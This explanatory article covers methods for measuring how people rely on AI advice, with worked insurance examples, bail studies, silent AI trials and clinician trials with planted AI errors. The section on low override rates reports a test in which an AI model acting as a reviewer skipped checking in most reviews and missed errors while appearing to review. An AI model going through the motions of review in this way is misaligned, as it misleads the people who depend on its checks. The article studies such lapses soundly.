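Guo and colleagues start from the reliance level, the share of disagreements in which a person takes the AI's answer. The handler took it in 120 of 240 disagreements, so her reliance level is 50 per cent. The best policy takes it in 150, or 62.5 per cent. She follows the AI less often than the best policy does, so by this definition she under-relies on it, even though she follows it on 15 claims where she shouldn't.

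They then compare four scores:

| Score | Meaning | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The better of the AI alone and the person alone | 880 |
| Benchmark | The best policy, given what she could recognise | 910 |
| Benchmark at her reliance level | The best use of following the AI on exactly 120 disagreements | 888 |
| Actual result | Her final answers | 872 |

The benchmark is the sum of the 720 claims on which both were right, the 130 the AI gets right with receipts, and the 60 the handler gets right without them. The score of 888 is for someone who may follow the AI on only 120 disagreements. She should use all 120 on claims with receipts, where the AI will be right about 104 times. Her own answers will be right on about 4 of the remaining 30 claims with receipts and on 60 of the 90 without. Adding these to the 720 gives 888.

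Reliance loss is the value lost because a person follows the AI too often or too seldom overall:

910 − 888 = 22 claims

Discrimination loss is the value lost because she follows it in the wrong cases, given how often she follows it:

888 − 872 = 16 claims

"Discrimination" here means telling cases apart, not unfair treatment. The two losses add up to the 38 claims that the best policy would have gained her. She lost 16 by following the AI on 15 claims without receipts instead of on 15 more claims with receipts. She lost the other 22 by not following it on another 30 claims with receipts.

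Guo and colleagues express both losses as a share of the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is the most that combining a person and an AI can add. Here the gap is 30 claims. The handler's reliance loss is 73 per cent of the gap and her discrimination loss is 53 per cent. They add up to more than 100 per cent because her actual result is below the baseline. If the gap is close to zero, even perfect judgement about when to follow the AI would hardly beat using the better of the two alone, which is more useful for the insurer to know than either percentage.

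The insurer can do the same calculation in money by replacing each count of right answers with the value of getting those claims right. The best policy is then the one with the lowest expected cost. Counting the value lost, and not just how far a person's reliance is from the ideal, avoids false alarms. Suppose that in another group of 90 disagreements the AI is right on 46 and the handler on 44. Always following the AI is the best policy, but a handler who never follows it gets only 2 fewer claims right.

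### Finding the groups in a real log

The benchmark depends on how finely the insurer divides its claims. If it treats all 240 disagreements as one group, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, and the benchmark is 880. With two groups, the benchmark is 910. If it treated every claim as its own group, the best policy would be to follow whichever of the handler and the AI was right on each disagreement, and the benchmark would rise to 960. That policy relies on hindsight, and the handler would again be counted as making 88 errors.

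Guo and colleagues faced this problem in experiments where people read long texts that were all different. They calculated an upper bound that treats the recorded data as the whole truth and a lower bound that uses broader groups. They formed the groups for the lower bound on one part of the data and checked that the policy still worked on another part. An insurer can do the same by finding groups in the claims from January to June and calculating the losses on claims from July to December. It should use only facts the handler could see when she decided.

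She may still know something that the groups don't capture. One sign would be that, within a group, she tends to follow the AI when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. She does not do this in the example, where the AI is right on 87 per cent of all the disagreements with receipts and on 87 per cent of those where she followed it. If it had been right on 95 per cent of the claims where she followed it and far fewer of the rest, she would probably have been noticing something that the log leaves out, and the benchmark of 910 would be too low.

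Guo and colleagues recalculated the results of three published experiments in this way, and each time reached conclusions that went beyond the original ones or differed from them. In one, people answered law school admission test questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues, who ran the experiment, suspected that explanations had failed to help because they made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the loss was discrimination loss, so persuading them to trust it less would have hardly improved their performance.

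In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than they were that the benchmark was barely above the baseline. The experiment could show whether people would defer to a more accurate AI, but it was a poor test of whether a person and an AI can do better together than either does alone.

The method treats each decision as a choice between the person's answer and the AI's, so it does not fit decisions about how much to pay, where a handler may settle on a figure between the two. It also does not separate the two causes of discrimination loss, which can arise when a handler misjudges either the AI's reliability on a certain kind of claim or her own.

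### A remedy for each loss

To reduce reliance loss, people need better information about how often the AI is right overall. The insurer could tell the handler that when she and the AI disagree about a theft claim, the AI is right two times in three. Having people answer before they see the AI's answer may also help. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues recalculated, people estimated the risk that a defendant would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's estimate immediately and others only after giving their own. The original study found no clear difference in accuracy, but those who answered first had lower reliance loss and slightly higher discrimination loss. Asking handlers to answer first, which produces the log, may therefore also change how they behave, so the insurer should not assume that handlers who skip this step have the same losses.

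Reducing discrimination loss requires information that helps the handler tell cases apart. The most direct approach is to tell her that when she and the AI disagree, the AI is right 87 per cent of the time on claims with receipts and 33 per cent of the time on claims without them. If she acted on this consistently, she would reach the benchmark of 910.

The wrong remedy can reduce a measured loss to zero while barely improving the work. Suppose a manager just tells the handler to follow the AI more, and she does so on 30 disagreements picked at random from the 120 where she now keeps her own answer. Her reliance level rises to the ideal 62.5 per cent and her reliance loss falls to zero. But only about 11 of those 30 claims have receipts, so she gains only 2 right answers instead of 22, and her discrimination loss rises from 16 to 36. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that a measure aimed at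 one loss will probably affect the other, so the insurer should recalculate both after any change.

Most explanations do not help people tell good AI advice from bad, though they are the usual way of trying to. Casolin and colleagues gave 274 people AI advice with no explanation, with the important features highlighted, with similar examples, or with both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with the advice alone. Explanations with examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to understand, but people who saw them also relied more on its wrong answers.

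Fok and Weld think that explanations help only when they let a person check the answer. Their example is an AI that says whether a maze has a way through. If it draws the path, anyone can check whether the line crosses a wall, which is much quicker than solving the maze. A list of the features that influenced the AI would not help. They compared 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people check the answer, and in all five people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. In 21 of the other 24, they did not. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when shown only the AI's answer and its confidence. For a theft claim, the equivalent explanation would be a link to the line on the receipt that proves the price.

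People may also judge an explanation by the wrong features. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, the presence of quotation marks predicted with 70 per cent accuracy which of two AI explanations a team would choose, but it was a poor predictor of whether the answer was right. How well the explanation showed an understanding of the question was a much better predictor of correctness, but teams mostly overlooked it. When the AIs and the humans disagreed, using the AIs' own confidence scores to pick the most confident answer did little better than chance.

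### One log, many rates of over-reliance

Researchers do not agree on how to calculate over-reliance and under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance and found three approaches. Ten experiments compared only the AI's answer with the person's final answer. Another ten used RAIR and RSR or something close to them. The last two measured how strongly the AI influences people towards good or bad decisions. The approaches also use conflicting terms, so giving up a wrong answer for the AI's right one is "correct AI reliance" in the second and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

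The choice of denominator alone can reverse the verdict on the handler. All of the rates below come from her 1,000 theft claims.

| Cases in the denominator | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| All cases where the AI was wrong (over) or right (under) | 64/120 = 53% | 64/880 = 7% |
| Cases where only the person was right (over) or only the AI (under) | 24/80 = 30% | 64/160 = 40% |
| All disagreements | 24/240 = 10% | 64/240 = 27% |
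| All cases where the first answer was right (over) or wrong (under) | 24/800 = 3% | 64/200 = 32% |

She badly over-relies on the AI and hardly ever under-relies according to the first row, but she under-relies more according to the other three. Anyone who compares over-reliance rates from different studies should first check which denominator each researcher used.

*AI, Take the Wheel* shows how much this matters. Teams of experienced quiz players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AIs, and then gave a final answer. The under-reliance rate of 3.9 per cent covers the 998 cases in which the team was wrong at first and at least one AI was right. In 820 of these, the team was unsure of its answer and had little reason to defend it. In the 178 where the team was confident, it missed the right answer 16.9 per cent of the time. About half of all misses came from 31 cases in which one AI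 had backed the team's wrong answer while the other was right, and teams failed to switch in 64.5 per cent of those.

The over-reliance rate of 1.7 per cent is a share of the 666 cases in which the team was right at first. In 604 of these, at least one AI agreed with the team, so there was little to mislead it. In the other 62, neither AI agreed, and teams gave up their right answer 12.9 per cent of the time, more than seven times the overall rate. The 12.9 per cent is the right figure to compare with the 30 per cent of cases in which the AI misled the claims handler.

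The study's two denominators add up to more than the 1,440 decisions it covers, so small differences between these rates should carry little weight. The study also used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are far weaker than current ones. Better models would change both how often teams need the AI and how often it misleads them.

Another reason not to borrow a rate from the literature is that in 20 of the 22 experiments Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online crowd workers. Seven of the experiments used a simulated AI, and most measured single encounters, while a claims handler sees the same system every day and gradually learns where it fails. The insurer needs its own log to find out whether her losses are smaller than a crowd worker's because she knows the work, or larger because she has stopped paying attention.

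### What a low override rate can hide

Many organisations record only overrides, because the software can count them without knowing the first answer or the outcome. The theft claims handler overrode the AI on 120 of 1,000 claims, or 12 per cent. This rate can fall because the AI is improving or because reviewers have stopped reading the cases, but managers often take a fall as a sign of improvement.

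The quantities in the earlier review formula show why. They are the AI's error rate *e*, the share *h* of its errors that reviewers catch, and the share *f* of its correct outputs that they reverse.

override rate = *e·h* + (1 − *e*)·*f*

A small *e* and a small *h* have the same effect on this number. Suppose the insurer has two offices, each with its own AI:

| | North office | South office |
|---|---|---|
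| AI wrong | 2% | 20% |
| Errors that reviewers catch | 70% | 7% |
| Correct outputs that they reverse | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Override rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 claims | 7 | 187 |

The north and south offices have the same override rate, but the south office makes more than 25 times as many wrong decisions. Its AI is poor and its reviewers approve nearly everything, while the north office has a good AI and attentive reviewers.

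*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes how an office comes to resemble the southern one. Reviewers who have more work than they can handle keep approving cases at the same reported rate, sometimes in batches that nobody has read, so the office appears to function from outside. The errors harm people who usually have no access to the log.

Lijo produced both patterns with an AI model as the reviewer. In one test, given no information about the drafts' quality, the model checked every line of 20 drafts and corrected nothing. In the test mentioned earlier, where Lijo told it that errors were much rarer than they were, it looked nothing up in 29 of 40 reviews, which explains why it missed most of the errors. A count of corrections would be zero for the careful reviews and for many of the careless ones. Records of what a reviewer opened or looked up would distinguish them, although such records show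 effort, not whether it would catch an error. One model following a prompt is also weak evidence about how people behave.

First answers also help here, because a reviewer who no longer reads the files will enter first answers that are little better than guesses and drop them whenever the AI disagrees, so her RSR will be close to zero. If the insurer has no first answers, it can audit a sample of agreements, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests. Suppose a second handler re-decides 200 accepted claims from each office without seeing the AI's answer or the original decision, and the insurer investigates every difference until it knows who was right. It should find about one error in the north office's 200 claims and about 38 in the south office's. If it cannot wait for real errors, it can insert known errors and see whether reviewers catch them.

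## Estimating the outcomes that human decisions hide

The calculations so far assume that the insurer eventually learns the right answer to every case. Sometimes nobody can learn it, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone sees. Bail is the standard example. After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant may go home until the trial. The court learns whether he would miss a hearing or be arrested again only if the judge releases him. If the judge detains him, an algorithm that recommended release may have been right, but nobody can tell from the court's records.

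Researchers call this the selective labels problem, where a "label" is the known outcome of a case. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the problem is common wherever people screen others in or out. A lender, for example, never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. The core difficulty, as D'Amour (2025) describes it in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, is that the evidence about a new system comes from the decision process that people hope to improve.

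Judges will probably find out if they release someone dangerous, but never if they detain someone harmless. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) suggests that this pushes decision-makers to be harsher, and evidence from Kentucky fits that view. In early 2011, judges there could see each defendant's risk level. About 90 per cent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 per cent of those. That June, a new law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) estimates that the recommendation itself raised releases without money bail by 30 to 40 per cent in borderline cases, although it contained no new information about risk. One explanation is that judges take less of the blame for a release that goes wrong if they followed an official recommendation.

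Testing an algorithm only on the defendants whom judges released, since their outcomes are known, can make it look better than it is. Judges may have detained some low-scoring defendants because of threats that were not in the algorithm's data. The low scorers who were released would then be safer than low scorers in general.

### Comparing judges with an algorithm at the same release rate

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. The judge in each case saw a report with risk scores from 1 to 6 and a recommendation to release or detain. The 62 judges overrode 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain. The study tests whether these overrides reduced misconduct, meaning missed court dates and new arrests.

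Comparing raw misconduct rates would be unfair, because some judges release more people than others. A strict judge who releases only the safest 70 per cent may see less misconduct than an algorithm that releases 85 per cent, even if she is no better at judging who is dangerous. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. For a judge who released 80 per cent of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 per cent with the lowest risk scores. In this comparison, a judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers will do exactly as well as it does, so any difference comes from how she ranks defendants by risk.

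The difficulty is that she will have detained some of that lowest-scoring 80 per cent. The researchers estimated the missing outcomes in three steps:

1. They took all defendants at or below a given risk score and estimated how many would commit misconduct if the court released every one of them. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random within each shift, so all the judges faced similar defendants. A judge who released everyone in this group would reveal the answer directly. Otherwise, the researchers drew a line through the judges' results and extended it to a release rate of 100 per cent. Suppose that judges who release 80 per cent of the group see 13 per cent misconduct, and those who release 90 per cent see 13.5 per cent. The line then reaches 14 per cent at full release.
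2. They repeated this for score cutoffs that correspond to releasing anywhere from just under 70 per cent of defendants to all of them. This gave the algorithm's misconduct rate at each judge's release rate, which they subtracted from her actual rate.
3. They estimated what share of judges did better or worse than the algorithm, with a correction for luck, because a judge with few cases can easily look much better or worse than she is.

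Overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 per cent. Automatic decisions at the same release rates would have prevented about 300 incidents a year. An estimated 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges did no better than they would have by choosing at random whom to release.

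The comparison with drawing lots is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. The extrapolated rate if everyone had been released is 14.7 per cent. These figures imply that only about 9 per cent of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct if released, well below the rate among those the judges did release. But the 14.7 per cent estimate has a standard error of 1 percentage point, and a change of that size would move the 9 per cent by about 6 points. The standard error is 14 points for the share of judges who did worse than chance and 6 points for the share who did worse than the algorithm.

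The method also assumes that judges were trying only to prevent misconduct, the sole aim the law allows them. Judges who cared more about violent crime than about missed hearings might look unskilled when they merely had different priorities. The researchers repeated the analysis for each type of misconduct and for a measure weighted by social cost, and got similar results. They also tested a more sophisticated algorithm, which outperformed an estimated 95 per cent of judges.

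The stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for similar-looking defendants, so they could not have been distinguished by their override rates. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The weaker judges reacted to irrelevant events. After a hearing for someone accused of committing a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, but the stronger judges' rate did not fall. The stronger judges set money bail less often and more often required things like addiction treatment. In a survey of 28 judges, they also gave more weight to defendants' mental health and finances.

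A court that abolished overrides would therefore lose some good ones. It could try to let only the best judges override, but the estimates for individual judges are too noisy to identify those judges reliably. The estimates do have some predictive value. A judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point worse relative to the algorithm in the first half of her cases was on average about 0.7 points worse in the second half.

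### Randomising who sees the advice

All the judges in that city could see the algorithm's recommendation, so the study cannot show whether it helped them. The Dane County trial by Ben-Michael and colleagues can, because the judge saw the recommendation in only a random half of the hearings. The court can see when someone released on a signature offends, but not when cash bail was needless. Random allocation nevertheless makes it possible to measure how much the recommendation changed the number of needless bail decisions, as these invented figures show:

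| Per 1,000 hearings | Without the recommendation | With the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released, did not offend | 560 | 570 |
| Released, offended | 190 | 180 |
| Cash bail, outcome unknown | 250 | 250 |

Because the allocation is random, both columns should contain about the same number of people, *N*, who would not offend if released. The judge released 560 of them without the recommendation and 570 with it, so she required needless cash bail from *N* − 560 and *N* − 570 people respectively. The recommendation therefore prevented 10 needless bail decisions, whatever *N* is. It also prevented 10 offences, so the judge made 20 fewer errors with it. Her total number of errors remains unknown because it depends on *N*. Without the recommendation, the total would be 330 if *N* is 700 and 430 if *N* is 800.

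In the actual trial, neither error changed significantly. By Ben-Michael and colleagues' counts, the judge required cash bail in about a quarter of hearings both with and without the recommendation.

The trial had no group of hearings in which the formula decided alone, so the researchers could only calculate the best and worst performance consistent with the data. Take 1,000 hearings in which the judge did not see the recommendation. At the trial's rates, she and the formula would agree on 699, so they would be right or wrong together in those cases. She would release 207 people for whom the formula recommended cash bail, and the court would see how they behaved. Suppose 140 behaved and 67 offended. She would also require cash bail from 94 people whom the formula would have released, and how they would have behaved if released is unknown.

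| Formula's errors minus the judge's | If all 94 would have behaved | If all 94 would have offended |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | +46 | +140 |
| Offences after release | −67 | +27 |
| All errors | −21 | +167 |

The formula makes more needless bail decisions in either case, but it could make fewer errors overall. If it does, whether the formula or the judge does better depends on how bad each kind of error is compared with the other. Even in the best case for the formula, the judge does better if a needless bail decision is at least 1.5 times as bad as an offence after release, because 46 needless decisions then outweigh 67 offences.

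The real results followed this pattern. The formula clearly led to more needless bail than the judge did, but the difference in offences after release was generally not statistically significant. For new crimes, the judge was preferable if a needless bail decision counted at least 1.78 times as much as a missed offence. The threshold was 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. The formula was not clearly better at any weight the researchers tried, from 0.01 to 100.

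The design requires that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision, so nobody should tell defendants whether the judge saw it. What she sees in one hearing must also not influence her decision in the next. A judge who learned from the recommendations which facts signal risk might apply the lesson to every hearing, which would make the recommendations look less useful than they were. To make this less likely, the researchers used only first arrests. Their definition of an error ignores whether cash bail would have prevented the offence. Their analysis covers about 40 per cent of the trial's cases, and they offer it as an illustration of the method. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report.

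### Why the two bail studies can both be right

Most judges did worse than the algorithm in one study, but in the Dane County study the judge did better than the formula. The most likely reason is that the tools' designers set different thresholds. The Dane County formula recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of hearings, while the judge required it in about 25 per cent. A formula that recommends bail that much more often will tend to make more needless recommendations, even if it ranks people by risk as well as the judge does. It might have done better by recommending bail for only the riskiest 25 per cent. In the other study, the algorithm recommended detention in 16 per cent of cases and judges detained 17 per cent, and the researchers removed the remaining differences by comparing the algorithm and judges at equal release rates.

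The studies also define error differently. Angelova and colleagues measured misconduct among released defendants, while Ben-Michael and colleagues also counted needless bail. If the algorithm and the judge release the same number of people, whichever does better under one definition also does better under the other, because releasing one fewer person who would offend means releasing one more who would not. If they release different numbers, the judge may do better under one definition and the algorithm under the other.

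The tools and the judges differed too. The first city had developed its own algorithm, tested it on local defendants and updated it several times. Dane County used the Public Safety Assessment, a general tool used by more than 40 counties, according to Albright. Judges in the first city usually decided from the written report before a hearing of less than five minutes, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm had missed. About one judge in ten there outperformed the algorithm, so a trial with only a few decision-makers could easily give a different result.

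Someone choosing a tool can learn different things from the two comparisons. Comparing at equal release rates shows whether the AI ranks cases better than staff do, while comparing at the tool's own threshold shows what would happen if the organisation switched it on as it is. An AI that fails only the second test may just need a different threshold.

### Running the AI silently

An organisation that cannot randomise anything can start by running the AI silently. The software records the AI's answers on live cases but hides them from the staff who make the decisions. Hospitals often do this before they let doctors use a new tool. In *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, for example, radiologists worked as usual while the AI assessed the same X-rays in the background.

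Silent running can reveal problems that tests on old data miss. *The silent trial* describes a model that predicts whether a baby's swollen kidney is obstructed. On earlier data, it ranked a random obstructed case above a random unobstructed one 90 per cent of the time. In silent use this fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance, because the babies' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had changed. After the team corrected these problems, the figure rose to between 85 and 91 per cent on two further sets of silent data. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that methods for silent trials vary and that formal guidance is lacking.

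Running the AI silently keeps it from influencing staff, but it does not reveal hidden outcomes. Suppose the insurer also sells phone insurance and receives 1,000 applications a month. An underwriter accepts or declines each one while an AI runs silently. A bad risk is a customer whose claims cost more than her premiums.

| | AI would accept | AI would decline |
|---|---|---|
| Underwriter accepted | 740, including 37 bad risks | 60, including 18 bad risks |
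| Underwriter declined | 110, outcome unknown | 90, outcome unknown |

The underwriter and the AI differ on 170 applicants. Of the 60 whom only the underwriter accepted, the AI would have been right to decline 18 and wrong to decline 42, so it makes 24 more errors than she does in this group. Whether it makes up for this depends on the 110 whom only the AI would have accepted.

The simplest estimate assumes that those 110 are like the 740 applicants both would accept, of whom 5 per cent were bad risks. About 5 or 6 of the 110 would then be bad risks, and the AI alone would make about 75 fewer errors a month than the underwriter. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out the conditions for an exact estimate. Among applicants with the same recorded facts, the underwriter's decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and she must accept some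 applicants of every type and decline others. The first condition fails if she notices something the records leave out.

The insurer can look for signs of this if it assigns applications to underwriters more or less at random. If underwriters know nothing beyond the recorded facts, then among applicants with the same recorded facts, those accepted by lenient underwriters should turn out to be bad risks no more often than those accepted by strict ones. If the lenient underwriters' applicants turn out to be bad risks more often, the strict underwriters are screening out risks that the records do not capture, and the estimate of 75 is too favourable to the AI.

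Another sign of trouble is that staff start to agree with the AI more often soon after the silent run begins, because someone may have seen its answers.

### Reporting bounds

The insurer can also report the range of possible results. If all 110 hidden applicants are good risks, the AI makes 86 fewer errors than the underwriter, and if all are bad risks, it makes 134 more. This range is too wide to show which is better, but the insurer can calculate the break-even point. If both kinds of error matter equally, the AI does better unless more than 39 per cent of the 110 are bad risks, which is nearly eight times the rate among the 740. The insurer's managers can discuss whether its underwriters are good enough at spotting bad risks for the rate to be that high.

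Worst-case bounds require no assumption about the hidden applicants, but the visible outcomes must be correct and final. If the number of known bad risks keeps rising as more customers make claims, the insurer has calculated the bounds too early.

Extra assumptions narrow the range. Suppose the insurer assumes that the 110 applicants are one to five times as risky as the 740, so between 5 and 25 per cent of them are bad risks. The AI then makes between 31 and 75 fewer errors. If outcomes discovered later fall outside the assumed range, the assumption was wrong.

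A good assumption about detained defendants can greatly narrow the estimates from bail data. When Angelova and colleagues assumed nothing about these defendants, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 per cent. They then extrapolated only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and considered both the worst and best possible outcomes for everyone beyond it. This showed that at least 87 per cent of judges did worse, close to the main estimate of 90 per cent. At the lower risk scores, at least one judge had usually released everyone, so few outcomes were left to guess.

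An insurer that worries mainly about rare, very expensive customers needs more than averages. *Hidden Tails* (2026) calculates bounds on the average loss in the worst cases. It also measures how much the remaining uncertainty would shrink if the outcomes in a particular group were known. It shows that a limited budget is best spent on the groups where revealing each outcome removes the most uncertainty for its cost.

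### Letting the AI decide a few cases

The most direct way to learn hidden outcomes is to let the AI decide a small random share of low-stakes cases. Phone insurance is suitable because a bad decision costs the insurer at most a few hundred pounds. The insurer can save money by sampling only from the 110 applicants a month whom the AI would accept and the underwriter would decline, since these cases determine the result.

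Suppose the insurer accepts a random tenth of them, which is 11 a month or 132 in a year. By the time their policies have ended, 20 have turned out to be bad risks. That is 15 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 10 to 22 per cent. This rate is well below the break-even point of 39 per cent, so the AI alone would make about 53 fewer errors a month. The rate is also three times the 5 per cent assumed in the simple estimate, so the underwriters knew something that was not in the records, but they were declining too many good applicants along with the bad ones.

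This method depends on a random draw. A cautious underwriter might remove the applicants who worry her most, which would make the AI look better than it is. The insurer should let software draw the sample, count any applicants who drop out, and check that those who remain resemble the applicants in the other disagreements on facts such as phone price and previous claims. A clear difference suggests that someone has interfered with the sample.

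The result also applies only to cases like those in the sample. If the AI is less accurate for expensive phones than for cheap ones, the insurer has good reason to doubt that the finding would apply to house insurance.

### Auditing a sample of overrides

Some outcomes are hidden only because nobody has looked. When a handler refuses a theft claim that the AI would have paid, an investigator may still be able to establish whether the theft happened. The insurer can investigate a random sample of such overrides. Relying on complaints instead would miss the many people with valid claims who never complain.

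An audit is harder when the decision prevented the event. No one can find out whether a detained defendant would have missed his hearing, so auditors can only make an informed guess. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses such guesses to evaluate predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. It evaluates the predictions with ordinary accuracy measures for patients whose outcome is certain and, separately, with experts' judgements of what would have happened for the rest. It treats those judgements as imperfect but clinically meaningful.

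Such an audit assumes that auditors can predict the hidden outcomes and that the original decision does not sway the auditors. The insurer should remove the AI's recommendation and the underwriter's decision from the files, and it can mix in files of applicants whose outcomes it already knows. If the auditors cannot tell the good risks from the bad among those known cases, or if two auditors often disagree about the same file, their opinions about declined applicants are little better than guesses. The insurer should then use bounds or a random sample instead.

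## Testing professionals with correct and incorrect AI answers

In a test, researchers choose cases whose answers they already know, so hidden outcomes are not a problem. They can also choose when the AI will be wrong, so they can measure over-reliance without waiting for real mistakes. Doctors have taken part in many such tests, usually working through written cases with a chatbot's help. Most of these trials were designed to detect only one of the two errors.

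### Comparing assisted doctors with the AI alone

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports an experiment from late 2023 that randomly assigned 50 American doctors to diagnose cases with or without GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal reference sources and had an hour for up to six cases adapted from real patients. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in scored both the reasoning and the final diagnosis. The median score was 76 per cent with GPT-4 and 74 per cent without it, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference ran from −4 to 8 points. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92 per cent.

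That last figure suggests that the doctors left a lot of good advice unused, though they did not necessarily reject it. Without that figure, GPT-4 would have appeared to offer little help. The researchers who ran the model alone had refined their prompt in advance and gave the model every question, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting and could choose how much to use it. The scoring may also have favoured a model that writes thorough answers, because only 2 of the 19 points depended on the final diagnosis.

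*Human-AI Collaboration in Clinical Reasoning* was a British replication in which 22 doctors each answered two cases with a model and two without. They averaged 73.7 per cent with the model and 66.3 per cent without it, so access helped this time, but assisted doctors still scored 21.3 points below the model alone. Their typed prompts showed that they had asked the model only 30 per cent of the case questions.

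When a doctor in such a trial gets a diagnosis wrong, researchers should check the transcript to see whether the AI gave her the right one. If it did, she under-relied on the AI. If it didn't, she had no correct answer to reject, and she may need a better interface or training in how to ask.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested a redesigned interface in which a customised GPT-4 analysed each case itself, then set its answer beside the clinician's, pointed out disagreements and criticised each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis first and averaged 85 per cent. The other 43 answered first and then revised their answers, which raised their average from 75 to 82 per cent. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, with a median of about 90, and its scores did not differ significantly from those of the assisted clinicians.

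This trial used the same cases and scoring as the one by Goh and colleagues, and the AI alone scored about the same in both, so a stronger model is unlikely to explain the improvement. The new workflow probably explains it, although fewer of these clinicians were new to chatbots, which may also have helped. But the AI-alone score came from only 30 responses, and this trial could easily have missed a real difference between the AI and the assisted clinicians. The 75 per cent baseline is also less reliable than one from a separate group, because those clinicians knew they would see an AI's opinion afterwards.

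The second opinion raised scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36 per cent of cases but lowered them in 8 per cent. It was also partly influenced by the clinician's answers. In a sample of cases where the AI had seen those answers, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when it had not seen them. An organisation that wants an independent second opinion should therefore have the AI answer before it sees the professional's answer, even if the software displays the AI's answer later.

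### Planting errors

To measure over-reliance, researchers need enough cases in which the AI is wrong. Qazi and co-authors created them in two trials in Pakistan. The first, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in 2025 with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

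Doctors who received error-free recommendations scored 84.9 per cent, and those who received flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. The statistically adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was right 90.5 per cent of the time without the planted errors and 76.1 per cent with them. These averages cover all six cases, but only three contained planted errors. If the errors affected only those three cases, the adjusted drop on them was about 28 points.

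The second trial, reported in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a warning cue intended to reduce automation bias. All 72 AI-trained doctors received six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors, but only one group saw the cue. It showed ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating and a traffic light that combined the judgements of three different AI models. Doctors who saw the cue scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.4 to 13.9).

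That total combines correct and incorrect recommendations, so it does not show which kind the doctors handled better. The cue also depends on other models detecting the error. They may detect a mistake inserted by a researcher more easily than one they would make themselves, in which case the cue would help less in practice.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues, who wrote all the advice themselves but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whether or not it was labelled as AI advice. To show that doctors trust AI too much, and not just advice in general, a study therefore needs a comparison group that is given the same errors but told they came from a colleague.

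### Why neither kind of case is enough

Consider three invented doctors who each get 75 per cent of cases right without AI. The first accepts every AI answer and the second ignores them all. The third judges each answer, and ends up right in 95 per cent of cases when the AI is right and 60 per cent when it is wrong. Their scores depend on how often the AI is wrong in the test:

| AI answers that are wrong | Accepts every answer | Ignores every answer | Judges each answer |
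|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 75% | 60% |
| Half | 50% | 75% | 77.5% |
| One in ten | 90% | 75% | 91.5% |
| None | 100% | 75% | 95% |

A test of how doctors use AI should include both correct and incorrect AI answers. If every answer is wrong, doctors who ignore the AI score highest, so a training course could raise scores by teaching blanket distrust. A test with only correct answers favors doctors who accept everything. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* describes a trial in which 121 clinicians assessed sore throats with AI advice that was meant to be correct. Their predictions improved, but the trial could not show what they would have done with bad advice.

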